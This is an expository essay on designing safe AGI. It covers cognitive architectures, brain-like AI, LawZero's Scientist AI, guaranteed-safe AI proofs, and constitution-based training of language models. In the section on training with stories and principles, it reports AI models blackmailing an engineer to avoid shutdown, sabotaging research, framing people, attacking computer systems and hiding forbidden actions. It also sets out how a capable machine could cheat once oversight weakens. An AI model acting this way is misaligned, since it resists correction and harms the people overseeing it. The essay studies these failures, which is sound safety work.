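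Suppose someone has swapped the tea and coffee between two kitchen cupboards, so the coffee is now on the left. A household machine sees Ann open the left cupboard. Beforehand, it assigned an 80% chance to her wanting tea, a 20% chance to her wanting coffee, and a 25% chance to her not having heard about the swap. She would open the left cupboard if she wanted tea and had not heard (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20), or if she wanted coffee and had heard (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). The chance that she wants tea is therefore 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%.

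Now suppose that the machine keeps bringing Ann coffee. An engineer can look at the module that represents her beliefs, find the false assumption that everyone has all the machine's information, and correct it without changing the module that represents her wishes. This would be much harder in a single large neural network. The proposal is also close to a normative design, because the theory of how people understand each other is an application of Bayes' rule.

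Mineault and colleagues say that many proposals in their roadmap are at a very early stage. They class cognitive architectures among approaches that study what task the brain solves, rather than the procedure it uses or the neurons that carry it out. They warn that relying on only one of these levels could miss details that make people robust.

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, propose a different modular design based on a theory of the cortex. One set of networks would predict what will happen next, and another would choose actions and send each choice to the predictive networks, as the brain's motor areas do. They would also add a memory for particular episodes. They criticise language models for being able to write "this avocado is soft" without ever having pressed one, and expect that learning from its own actions would help a system recognise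 and reject its own false statements. They add that models which reason step by step generalise poorly to unfamiliar puzzles such as those in the test ARC-AGI-2, but later models have done much better on that test, which weakens this evidence.

In this design, an engineer would know which network predicts and which one acts, which is useful because a harmful action could result from a false prediction or a bad choice, and the two need different repairs. But Rao and colleagues suggest that each predictive network could be a transformer, the kind of network language models use. In that case, the engineer would know what each network was for but not what it had learned.

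In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists four difficulties with relying on inspection. Some of what a mind learns may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if someone could understand any single item by studying it carefully, there would be millions to study. The machine would keep learning, so people would have to keep pausing it to check again. A competitor that never paused would get ahead. He supports research on inspection but doesn't want anyone to depend on it alone.

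How much of a brain-like AGI people could inspect depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch, which is disputed. Byrnes claims that it does, and he lists the probabilistic programming school, whose methods Mineault and colleagues want to scale up, among those who would probably disagree. If that school is right, the mind has a good deal of innate structure, and engineers who copied it would know what many of the parts represent. If Byrnes is right, programmers would write only the small steering part, and most of the machine would consist of unlabelled patterns it had learned. Randall O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Jilk and Herd, has also endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Engineers could build a machine from labelled modules even if the brain has none, but they could not cite the brain as proof that the machine would work.

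### How much of the case survives

The human mind is still good evidence that builders can reach general intelligence without a complete theory of rationality. It is much weaker evidence that they will do so safely, because every existing trustworthy mind has social drives that nobody yet knows how to copy.

Reasoning from human behaviour is still useful for anticipating trouble. Anyone who knows people can predict that a human-like AGI might lie, flatter or abuse its power. But to trust it when it behaves well, they would need to know that its good behaviour came from the same source as a good person's, and Jilk and his co-authors had no way to establish that. Inspection could help, most clearly with modules whose contents people have written or can check against the world, like the one for Ann's beliefs, but it would help least with the learned desires that matter most.

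Much therefore depends on the order of researchers' discoveries. If they understand sympathy before they understand how the cortex learns, a cognitively inspired design could be a reasonable choice for the first AGI. If they understand the cortex first, they will be able to build the kind of AGI that Bostrom considered the least safe.

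## Trained systems and where explicit principles enter them

Nobody understands human sympathy or the cortex well enough to build an AGI from them, or has a complete theory of good reasoning. The strongest AI systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were built without such an understanding or theory. Their developers start with a large neural network with random parameters and adjust them until the network predicts the next word well in an enormous collection of text. They then train it on examples of good conversations. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded by human raters, other AI models or automatic tests.

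The word-prediction stage uses a norm of rational belief. Suppose people complete a sentence with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" the other 30%. Training penalises the network by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A network that gives "rain" 70% has an average penalty of about 0.61, and one that gives it 90% has an average penalty of about 0.76. The average penalty is lowest at 70%, so the network does best by giving accurate probabilities.

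But these are probabilities of what people will write, not of the weather, and the penalty does not specify how the network should compute them. Nobody has shown that a large language model's main parts approximate a normative theory, so it is not a normative design. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Mazeika and colleagues found consistent preferences in finished models, but nobody had designed those preferences.

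A trained network is not a cognitively inspired design either. Engineers loosely based its units on neurons, and it often responds as a person would because it learned from human writing. But like Centaur, it reproduces what people do without using a theory of how they do it.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks trained systems win because general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues this from 70 years of AI research and says researchers keep having to relearn it. In 1997 a program based on massive search defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that contained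 knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

Built-in knowledge helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it. Suppose it lets a program match a general one that has ten times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, the general program catches up in less than seven years. The hand-built program would keep its lead if it improved just as fast, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and make extra computation harder to use.

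Sutton argues against "building in how we think we think", a phrase that describes a cognitive architecture like Soar well. His argument applies less to the brain-like AGI that Steven Byrnes expects, because its builders would mainly copy a learning procedure, which is the kind of thing Sutton wants researchers to build in.

Normative designs also fare better than one might expect. The program that beat Kasparov looked ahead through possible moves, as in Shannon's ideal solution to chess, and AIXI consists only of search and learning. Problems arise when people try to make AIXI practical. Sutton wants machines to find the good approximations, but Veness and colleagues chose theirs by hand, including the suffix trees and the rule for exploring.

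The lesson is about performance, and doesn't show that people will understand or be able to correct the systems that perform best. Someone might accept a weaker system in order to understand it, but that makes Shane Legg's objection harder to answer, because a team that gives up the most effective methods is even less likely to build the first AGI.

If the first AGI is a trained system, its builders will not choose how it reasons, but they can apply explicit principles to what the training rewards, what software surrounds the network and what text it learns from. For years, the leading companies published little work on such designs. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, and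 two were about making systems safe by design. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected work on safety by design to progress slowly without money or effort from outside the companies.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

Some of that effort now comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its main project is Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, few affordances and no goals. People could use it to speed up science, check what other AI systems are about to do, and study how to build more intelligent ones safely.

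Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that ordinary training produces goals nobody intended. A network that learns to write like people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. If it is then rewarded for pleasing its raters, it learns to influence them. They propose instead a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output for "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is 0.05, which is the probability of rain rather than the probability that somebody would write that sentence.

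Most text mixes facts with opinions, lies and guesses, so it has to go through a process called contextualisation before training. Measurements, proved theorems and the results of running programs count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular source said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company said this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.

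A company's statement that its product is safe may be weak evidence, as Bayes' rule shows with some invented numbers. Suppose half of all such products are safe, and companies describe 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. The statement then raises the probability of safety from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. If an independent test passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass then raises the probability to about 91%. A network that only imitated text might call the product safe because most people who wrote about it did.

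The Predictor has to learn about truth from a dataset that mostly records what people said. If a company says its product is safe, for example, the training includes "the product is safe" among the possible hidden causes of that statement. A second network, the Explainer, generates other possible causes. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour true facts because one fact can explain what many sources said. They describe this as an assumption that experiments would have to confirm, and they do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth.

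A predictor could also become accurate by influencing the outcomes it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who is asked to predict the result of the World Cup and could make sure of being right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To avoid rewarding this kind of behavior, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training. Developers may score the Predictor only against a fixed set of past data. They may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after they released its predictions. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, but training would never have rewarded it for bringing them about.

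Ordinary software would decide whether to release each answer. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that figure, the software queries the Predictor for the probability that releasing it would cause a harm on the designers' list, and for the probability of the same harm if the user gets no answer. If these are 30% and 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the software would withhold it.

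### How much the safety theorem proves

Training might still produce, by accident, a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Predictors that score equally well in training are grouped together. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, among networks before training. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

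Nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards such coordination.

The weak point is that mistakes can be coordinated without a plan. One false general belief, such as that accidents almost never happen in a certain kind of laboratory, could lower thousands of estimates together. The theorem still applies, because its definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't depend on the source of the errors. But if simple false beliefs like this are common among networks that score well, R may be much larger than Bengio and colleagues expect.

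The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would believe given the same data and starting beliefs, so a hazard that the data don't reveal can go undetected. Scientist AI is better placed than AIXI here, because a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset can't avoid evidence by not pulling a lever. Its starting beliefs still matter where the data are sparse, and Bengio and colleagues have to assume that nobody has rigged those beliefs. The proof leaves out several other dangers, including deliberate misuse, queries designed to fool the Predictor, and agents that other people build on top of it.

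LawZero accepts that the Predictor would not care about moral principles, though it could estimate whether an action violates one. The Predictor's designers would have to express their values in the list of harms.

Scientist AI could count as a normative design, even though it is trained, if someone showed that its Predictor gave nearly the same answers as an ideal Bayesian. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would approach those answers with enough computation, but someone would still have to show that a real network had come close.

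LawZero has not yet released such a network. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Of the three papers LawZero lists as its research, two explain the idea of Scientist AI, and the third reports that ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

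A guardrail is a much smaller project than an AGI and may be more likely to succeed. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the long-term plan requires training a system from scratch in a way that departs from the standard method. They think it would take substantial research to learn whether the plan and the standard method can be combined. A guardrail can be useful sooner, but the system behind it would still be an ordinary trained agent.

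### Proofs about what the system may do

LawZero's software relies on a probability estimate to decide what to release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something stricter, which is to require a proof. Bengio is one of the co-authors. Their approach has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
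- **A safety specification** states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, a warehouse robot could have a world model in which people stand still, the robot detects anyone within 4 metres, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. The specification is that the robot never drives into a person. At speed v the robot needs v² / (2 × 2) metres to stop, so the verifier can prove that it meets the specification at any speed up to 4 metres per second.

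A few lines of ordinary code can enforce the robot's speed limit without anyone having to understand the neural network that chooses its route. This is a big advantage, because it is hard to prove anything about a neural network directly. Dung and Mai attribute this difficulty to the network being a highly non-linear model of processes that are often chaotic themselves, such as human behaviour.

Until recently, the amount of work needed to write proofs was a serious objection to this plan. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier et al., 2013) describes six years of collaborative work on a single result about finite groups. That result is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, whose full proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff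 had produced a computer-checked version of the whole classification in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

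Designers could make practical use of proof on this scale. An AI system could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof, so the people in charge would not have to trust the AI. If engineers changed the robot's brakes, they could have a new proof in hours.

They would still have to read the specification carefully. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

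The robot's specification, "never drives into a person", permits it to knock a shelf onto someone. When proofs are easy to produce, engineers can look for gaps like this by using the verifier to check whether a person could be hurt while the robot still met its specification. This works only if they think to check for such harm and their world model includes shelves.

A proof can't make the world model true. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the robot needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so it hits someone 4 metres away even though the proof contains no mistake. Mathematicians don't have this problem when they prove a result such as Fermat's Last Theorem, because the axioms of arithmetic settle what a whole number is. No axioms settle how slippery a warehouse floor is, so someone has to measure it.

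Both problems would be far harder to solve for an AGI. Its world model would have to cover people, markets and other AI systems, and its specification would have to define harm to any of them. MIRI found even the goal of making diamond too hard to define.

One could use a system like Scientist AI's Predictor as the world model, but the proof would be only as reliable as the Predictor. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, in which case the plan would cause a catastrophe one time in ten. The true risk is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times the figure in the proof. Making the proof easier to produce or more rigorous would barely reduce that risk.

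Dung and Mai point out that a mathematical guarantee of safety may rest on a formal definition too narrow to exclude some catastrophes. A provably safe system may also perform too poorly for anyone to use. These difficulties matter less for limited tasks with measurable requirements, such as controlling access to a computer network. Guaranteed Safe AI could therefore constrain a trained AGI at many points well before anyone could use it to certify the AGI as a whole.

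### Norms that a network learns from text

Nobody can define blackmail mathematically, but people can describe it in words, and language models can learn from such descriptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains how the company wants the model to behave and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. These documents contain moral and behavioural norms, not norms of rational belief and choice.

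Developers can use such a document in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an evaluator model rates a second model's answers against the written principles, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. They can also train a model on text about the principles, as they would on any other subject.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to teach Claude better conduct, after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations with users in which the model never acted on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved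 worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in three kinds of test, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
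| Similar examples in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens (word fragments) | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who faced dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice is the most interesting case because it looked so little like the tests. Typically, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asked Claude what to do. Claude had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. The model trained on this advice also did better in a separate, broader assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests.

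Training a model on imitations of a test can make its test results misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone. Their data fit this conclusion but do not rule out other explanations. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%, but the revision may have improved the answers in many ways besides giving better reasons.

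In other experiments, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for instance one that set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers hoped the model would generalise as a psychologically healthy person might. The design therefore draws on human cognition again, but the model imitates it from text instead of copying its mechanisms.

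### When the lesson does not carry over

OpenAI had less success with stories. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action, another on the same number in which they chose the wrong action, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

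On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the models that had read about good and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good AIs.

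The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, far more than the 30 million in Anthropic's set of psychological stories, so quantity alone is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explained a particular character and its principles. Anthropic also gave its models safety training afterwards, which may have strengthened the documents' effect.

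Anthropic's later experience also supports caution. Jack Lindsey, of its interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had already warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that their tests could not rule out catastrophic behaviour.

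### Learned norms and built-in norms

A Soar programmer can forbid collisions with a rule that rejects any movement the agent expects to cause a collision. The rule applies from the first day, including in places the programmer has never seen, and anyone can read it. Developers have to rely mainly on tests to check a norm that a network has learned. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 5%. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the calculation holds only for situations like those in the tests.

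Later training can also weaken a learned norm. Anthropic's improvements survived reinforcement learning, but most of the differences between OpenAI's models disappeared. A model that explains its good behaviour well may not be acting on that explanation. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The contrast is smaller for norms that nobody can state precisely. The rule against collisions works only if the agent recognises that a movement will cause one. To build in a rule against manipulating people, programmers would need a way to detect manipulation, and the best available detector is another trained network. The rule would be in the code, but what that network had learned would determine when it applied. A learned norm can also extend to cases nobody foresaw, as when training Claude to give advice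 made it less likely to commit blackmail.

The loss from teaching a norm instead of building it in depends on the norm. A company can prevent an AI from transferring money without human approval by keeping the necessary password from the AI, and it can have a computer check a proof that the surrounding software has no other way to make a payment. It can't do the same to stop the AI from flattering the person who gives the approval, so it has to rely on training and on what people can learn by examining the system while it works.

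## What complete cognitive systems can teach

A working system can teach people the most about minds if it is complete, with perception, memory, learning, reasoning and action all running together, and if people understand its mechanism well enough to derive testable predictions from it. No existing system meets all of these conditions. The human brain is complete, but people don't understand most of its mechanism. Nobody can run AIXI, although its mechanism is specified exactly.

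### Why separate experiments don't add up

Allen Newell, a founder of AI who also worked in psychology, commented on the papers from a psychology symposium in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973). He admired the papers but doubted that they would ever combine into a theory of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Asking such questions was like playing twenty questions with nature. The strategy is powerful if every answer is final, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. But psychologists' questions were hardly ever settled. For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to alternate. Psychologists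 had spent 18 years and hundreds of papers arguing about why, and Newell had just read another explanation.

Newell thought the trouble was that a person can do the same task in several ways. An experimenter who doesn't know which method someone used can't tell what the result means, and averaging over different methods can produce a pattern that no individual shows. In one of the symposium papers, the time people took to say how many dots they saw rose by 66 milliseconds per dot. When the researcher looked at a single person and left out trials with eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

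Most theories also lacked a control structure, the rules that determine which mental operation comes next. Knowing what a calculator's buttons do isn't enough to predict which calculation someone will do with it. When a theory has no control structure, a theorist can always explain a result that doesn't fit by proposing another sequence of operations.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, study one complex task, such as chess, in full, or build a single program that does many tasks. Newell spent much of his later career on the single program, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015). It became Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992.

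Newell wanted a single program for many tasks because it would force theorists to commit to a mechanism. Centaur, the network that predicts human responses in 160 tasks, covers many tasks without meeting that aim, because it has no stated control structure that a psychologist could test.

### Parts that work alone and fail together

One of Newell's examples was a model of how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. Suppose someone works out 7 × 638 = 4,466, remembers it while working out 10 × 638 = 6,380, and adds the two to get 10,846. Under ACT-R's memory rule, with the usual decay and a retrieval threshold of −1, a number stored once remains available for about 7.4 seconds. The person will therefore get the right answer if the second multiplication takes five seconds, but will have forgotten the 4,466 if it takes ten. Testing the multiplication and the memory separately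 would not reveal this problem.

A similar failure could be dangerous in an AGI. An AGI that had to remember an instruction to ask before deleting files, rather than a number, might follow it during short tasks and lose it during long ones. Separate tests of its memory and its obedience could miss this failure.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, met this problem while building large systems by hand, including software that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children and a radio-show host that learned not to interrupt its guests. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) reports that both systems stopped working if anyone removed a single piece. Some of Thórisson's systems had more than 80 modules. Testing 80 modules separately takes 80 tests, but testing every pair takes 3,160, and some failures involve three or more modules.

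Thórisson concluded that people could not build a general intelligence from hand-built modules, because the modules depend on each other in fixed ways and the whole system cannot reorganise itself as it learns. He proposed letting systems generate their own code and organise themselves. His experience supports studying whole systems, but self-organisation would make the interactions between their parts harder to inspect, so there is little reason to expect a capable system to be easy to understand.

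Whole systems might also help designers decide which features of the human mind a machine needs. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, argue that a good general theory of intelligence would both describe how people think and guide the design of computers. On this view, designers need to know why any intelligent system should have a feature before they copy it from people. One way to find out is to build one system with the feature and another without it.

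### Goertzel's case for building first

Ben Goertzel, the designer of OpenCog, wanted theory to come from experiments like these. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had told him that building an AGI without proving it safe amounted to killing everyone. He answered in October 2010 with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he reconstructed one from four claims:

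- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level will quite likely improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it.
- If it does so without a provably friendly design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

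He found the first claim reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, since they have already changed many times, and he expected a gradual approach to rapid self-improvement. He had no strong view about how rapid self-improvement would end.

Goertzel's doubts weaken the claim that disaster is "highly likely" more than the claim that AGI is "dangerous". If, for example, there is a 30% chance of rapid self-improvement and a 50% chance that it ends in disaster, the risk is 15%, which is far from near-certain but still enormous. Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people misusing early systems.

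He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knows how to write "friendliness" as a precise goal. GOLEM, his own design for a machine that might provably keep its goals, needed far too much computation to build. He suspected that any general intelligence with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

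Goertzel therefore proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would use the results to form a theory of both. Humanity would then decide whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. The plan relies on people still being able to choose when the theory is ready. The early systems must be advanced enough that researchers can learn about AGI from them but too weak to take that choice away from people, and developers must be willing to stop.

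### Educating a machine

Pei Wang reached a similar conclusion from his theory of intelligence. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, he argued that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience. It uses its beliefs to derive new goals from old ones, and because its knowledge is limited, the new goals may not serve the old ones. For example, a machine whose original goal is to keep a house warm might derive the goal of getting fuel, then the goal of getting money to buy it, and years later it might pursue money even while the house is cold.

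Wang concluded that a safe AGI would result mainly from education. Its designers could choose its first goals but could not control all its later experience, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never commit a crime. People would learn to educate AGIs mostly by working with "baby AGIs". Even a well-educated AGI might do harm through ignorance in a new situation, so Wang thought nobody could guarantee safety.

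Goertzel also planned to teach OpenCog much as parents teach a child. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Muehlhauser disagree about whether a machine that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would keep that goal. Goertzel suspected that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that real minds rely largely on other processes, and that these would lead an intelligent machine away from such a stupid goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

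In his reply, Muehlhauser distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it adopts as a means to other goals. He agreed that experience would change an agent's instrumental goals, but he expected an advanced agent to protect its final goals, as Gandhi would by refusing the pill in MIRI's example. Suppose the heating machine expects 100 warm days if it keeps its goal and 20 if it comes to care only about money. It judges the change by its present goal, so it prefers to keep that goal.

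This reply works if the machine has a definite final goal, can foresee the change and can prevent it. Wang was describing a system whose goals drift without any decision to change them, as a person may gradually come to live for work. A more capable machine might notice the drift and stop it. Wang and the reply could both be right about different stages, if goals drift in baby AGIs and become fixed in mature ones. That would be a problem for Wang's plan, because teachers would learn their methods on pupils that were still easy to change, and those methods might not work on mature ones.

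Muehlhauser also denied that safety research has to wait for baby AGIs. People can't tell a machine to do what they want partly because they don't know exactly what they want, and philosophers and computer scientists can work on that now. When Wang said that more safety requires more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether this included research to make bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

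Readers of the dialogue argued about how reassuring the comparison with children is. One said people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. Another replied that most become average people, not Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Experience since 2012 partly supports both sides. As Muehlhauser said, people could study safety problems before any AGI existed, and MIRI did so for years, but it did not finish in time to guide the builders of today's systems. As Wang and Goertzel expected, developers learned much of what they know about training by working with imperfect systems. Those lessons have carried over to some new situations but not others, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments with stories about well-behaved AIs showed. None of this experience involved a system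 that people could no longer correct.

What we learn from a weak system's behaviour applies to a stronger system only if the behaviour has the same cause in both. Imagine a machine that would gain 5 points by breaking a rule and lose 10 if its teachers caught it. They catch 90% of violations, so breaking the rule is worth 5 − 9 = −4 points on average, and the machine obeys. Later it becomes so capable that they would catch only 20%. Breaking the rule is now worth 5 − 2 = +3 points, and the machine cheats. Its motives haven't changed. It obeyed for years because its teachers were likely to catch it, so its obedience was better evidence of their vigilance than of its character.

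If the teachers had seen this calculation inside the young machine, they could have predicted the later failure. Experiments with early systems are therefore much more informative when people can examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Cognitive architectures, simulated brains and language models show how far researchers have got in examining mechanisms.

### ACT-R, where people wrote the mechanism

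ACT-R is the easiest of these to inspect because its designers wrote its memory and control rules. For example, its rule for forgetting underestimates the benefit of spaced study. Suppose a student studies a fact twice and takes a test 30 days after the second session. If the sessions are one day apart, the simple formula gives an activation of ln(1/√31 + 1/√30), or about −1.02. If they are 30 days apart, it gives about −1.17. The formula therefore predicts worse recall when the sessions are spread out, although real students often remember more that way.

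This failure is useful because it shows which part of the theory to repair, the single fixed rate of decay.

A model of a whole task is harder to test because it has more numbers to adjust. Donald Dansereau, who wrote the model of mental multiplication that Newell admired, dealt with this by timing each step in separate small experiments. He used those times in the full simulation instead of choosing values to make the total match. If such a model predicts 12 seconds and people take 20, the extra eight seconds must come from something the experiments did not capture, such as people using a different method from the one the model assumes, or an interaction between steps.

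ACT-R provides the memory and the control rules but leaves open the method for doing a task. A researcher usually writes the knowledge for each task, so a good fit to human data is evidence for the architecture and the researcher's choices together. The mechanism is completely known, but it isn't a complete mind, because the researcher still supplies much of what makes people generally intelligent, including the ability to find a method for a task they have never seen.

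### A fly's brain in a computer

If a simulated brain's wiring already contains a method, nobody has to write one for it. The fruit fly is the only animal with legs whose brain and nerve cord scientists have mapped almost completely. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections, built from a map of the fly's brain.

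The simulated neurons are very simple. Each adds up the signals it receives while the total slowly leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and raises or lowers the total in each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections between them. Shiu and colleagues took nearly every number from earlier measurements and adjusted only one, the strength assigned to every connection. At the value they chose, a signal would have to arrive through about 160 connections at once to make a resting neuron fire without other input.

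Switching on the sugar-tasting neurons in a simulated fly brain made the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube fire in every run. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They then used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its feeding tube, and tested the predictions by switching on each type with light in living flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to cause extension did so, as did four of the 95 predicted not to. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no" would have scored 87%, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

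The simulation also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, though not completely if the sugar was strong. Living flies behaved this way, which corrected researchers' earlier view that these neurons attracted flies to mild salt.

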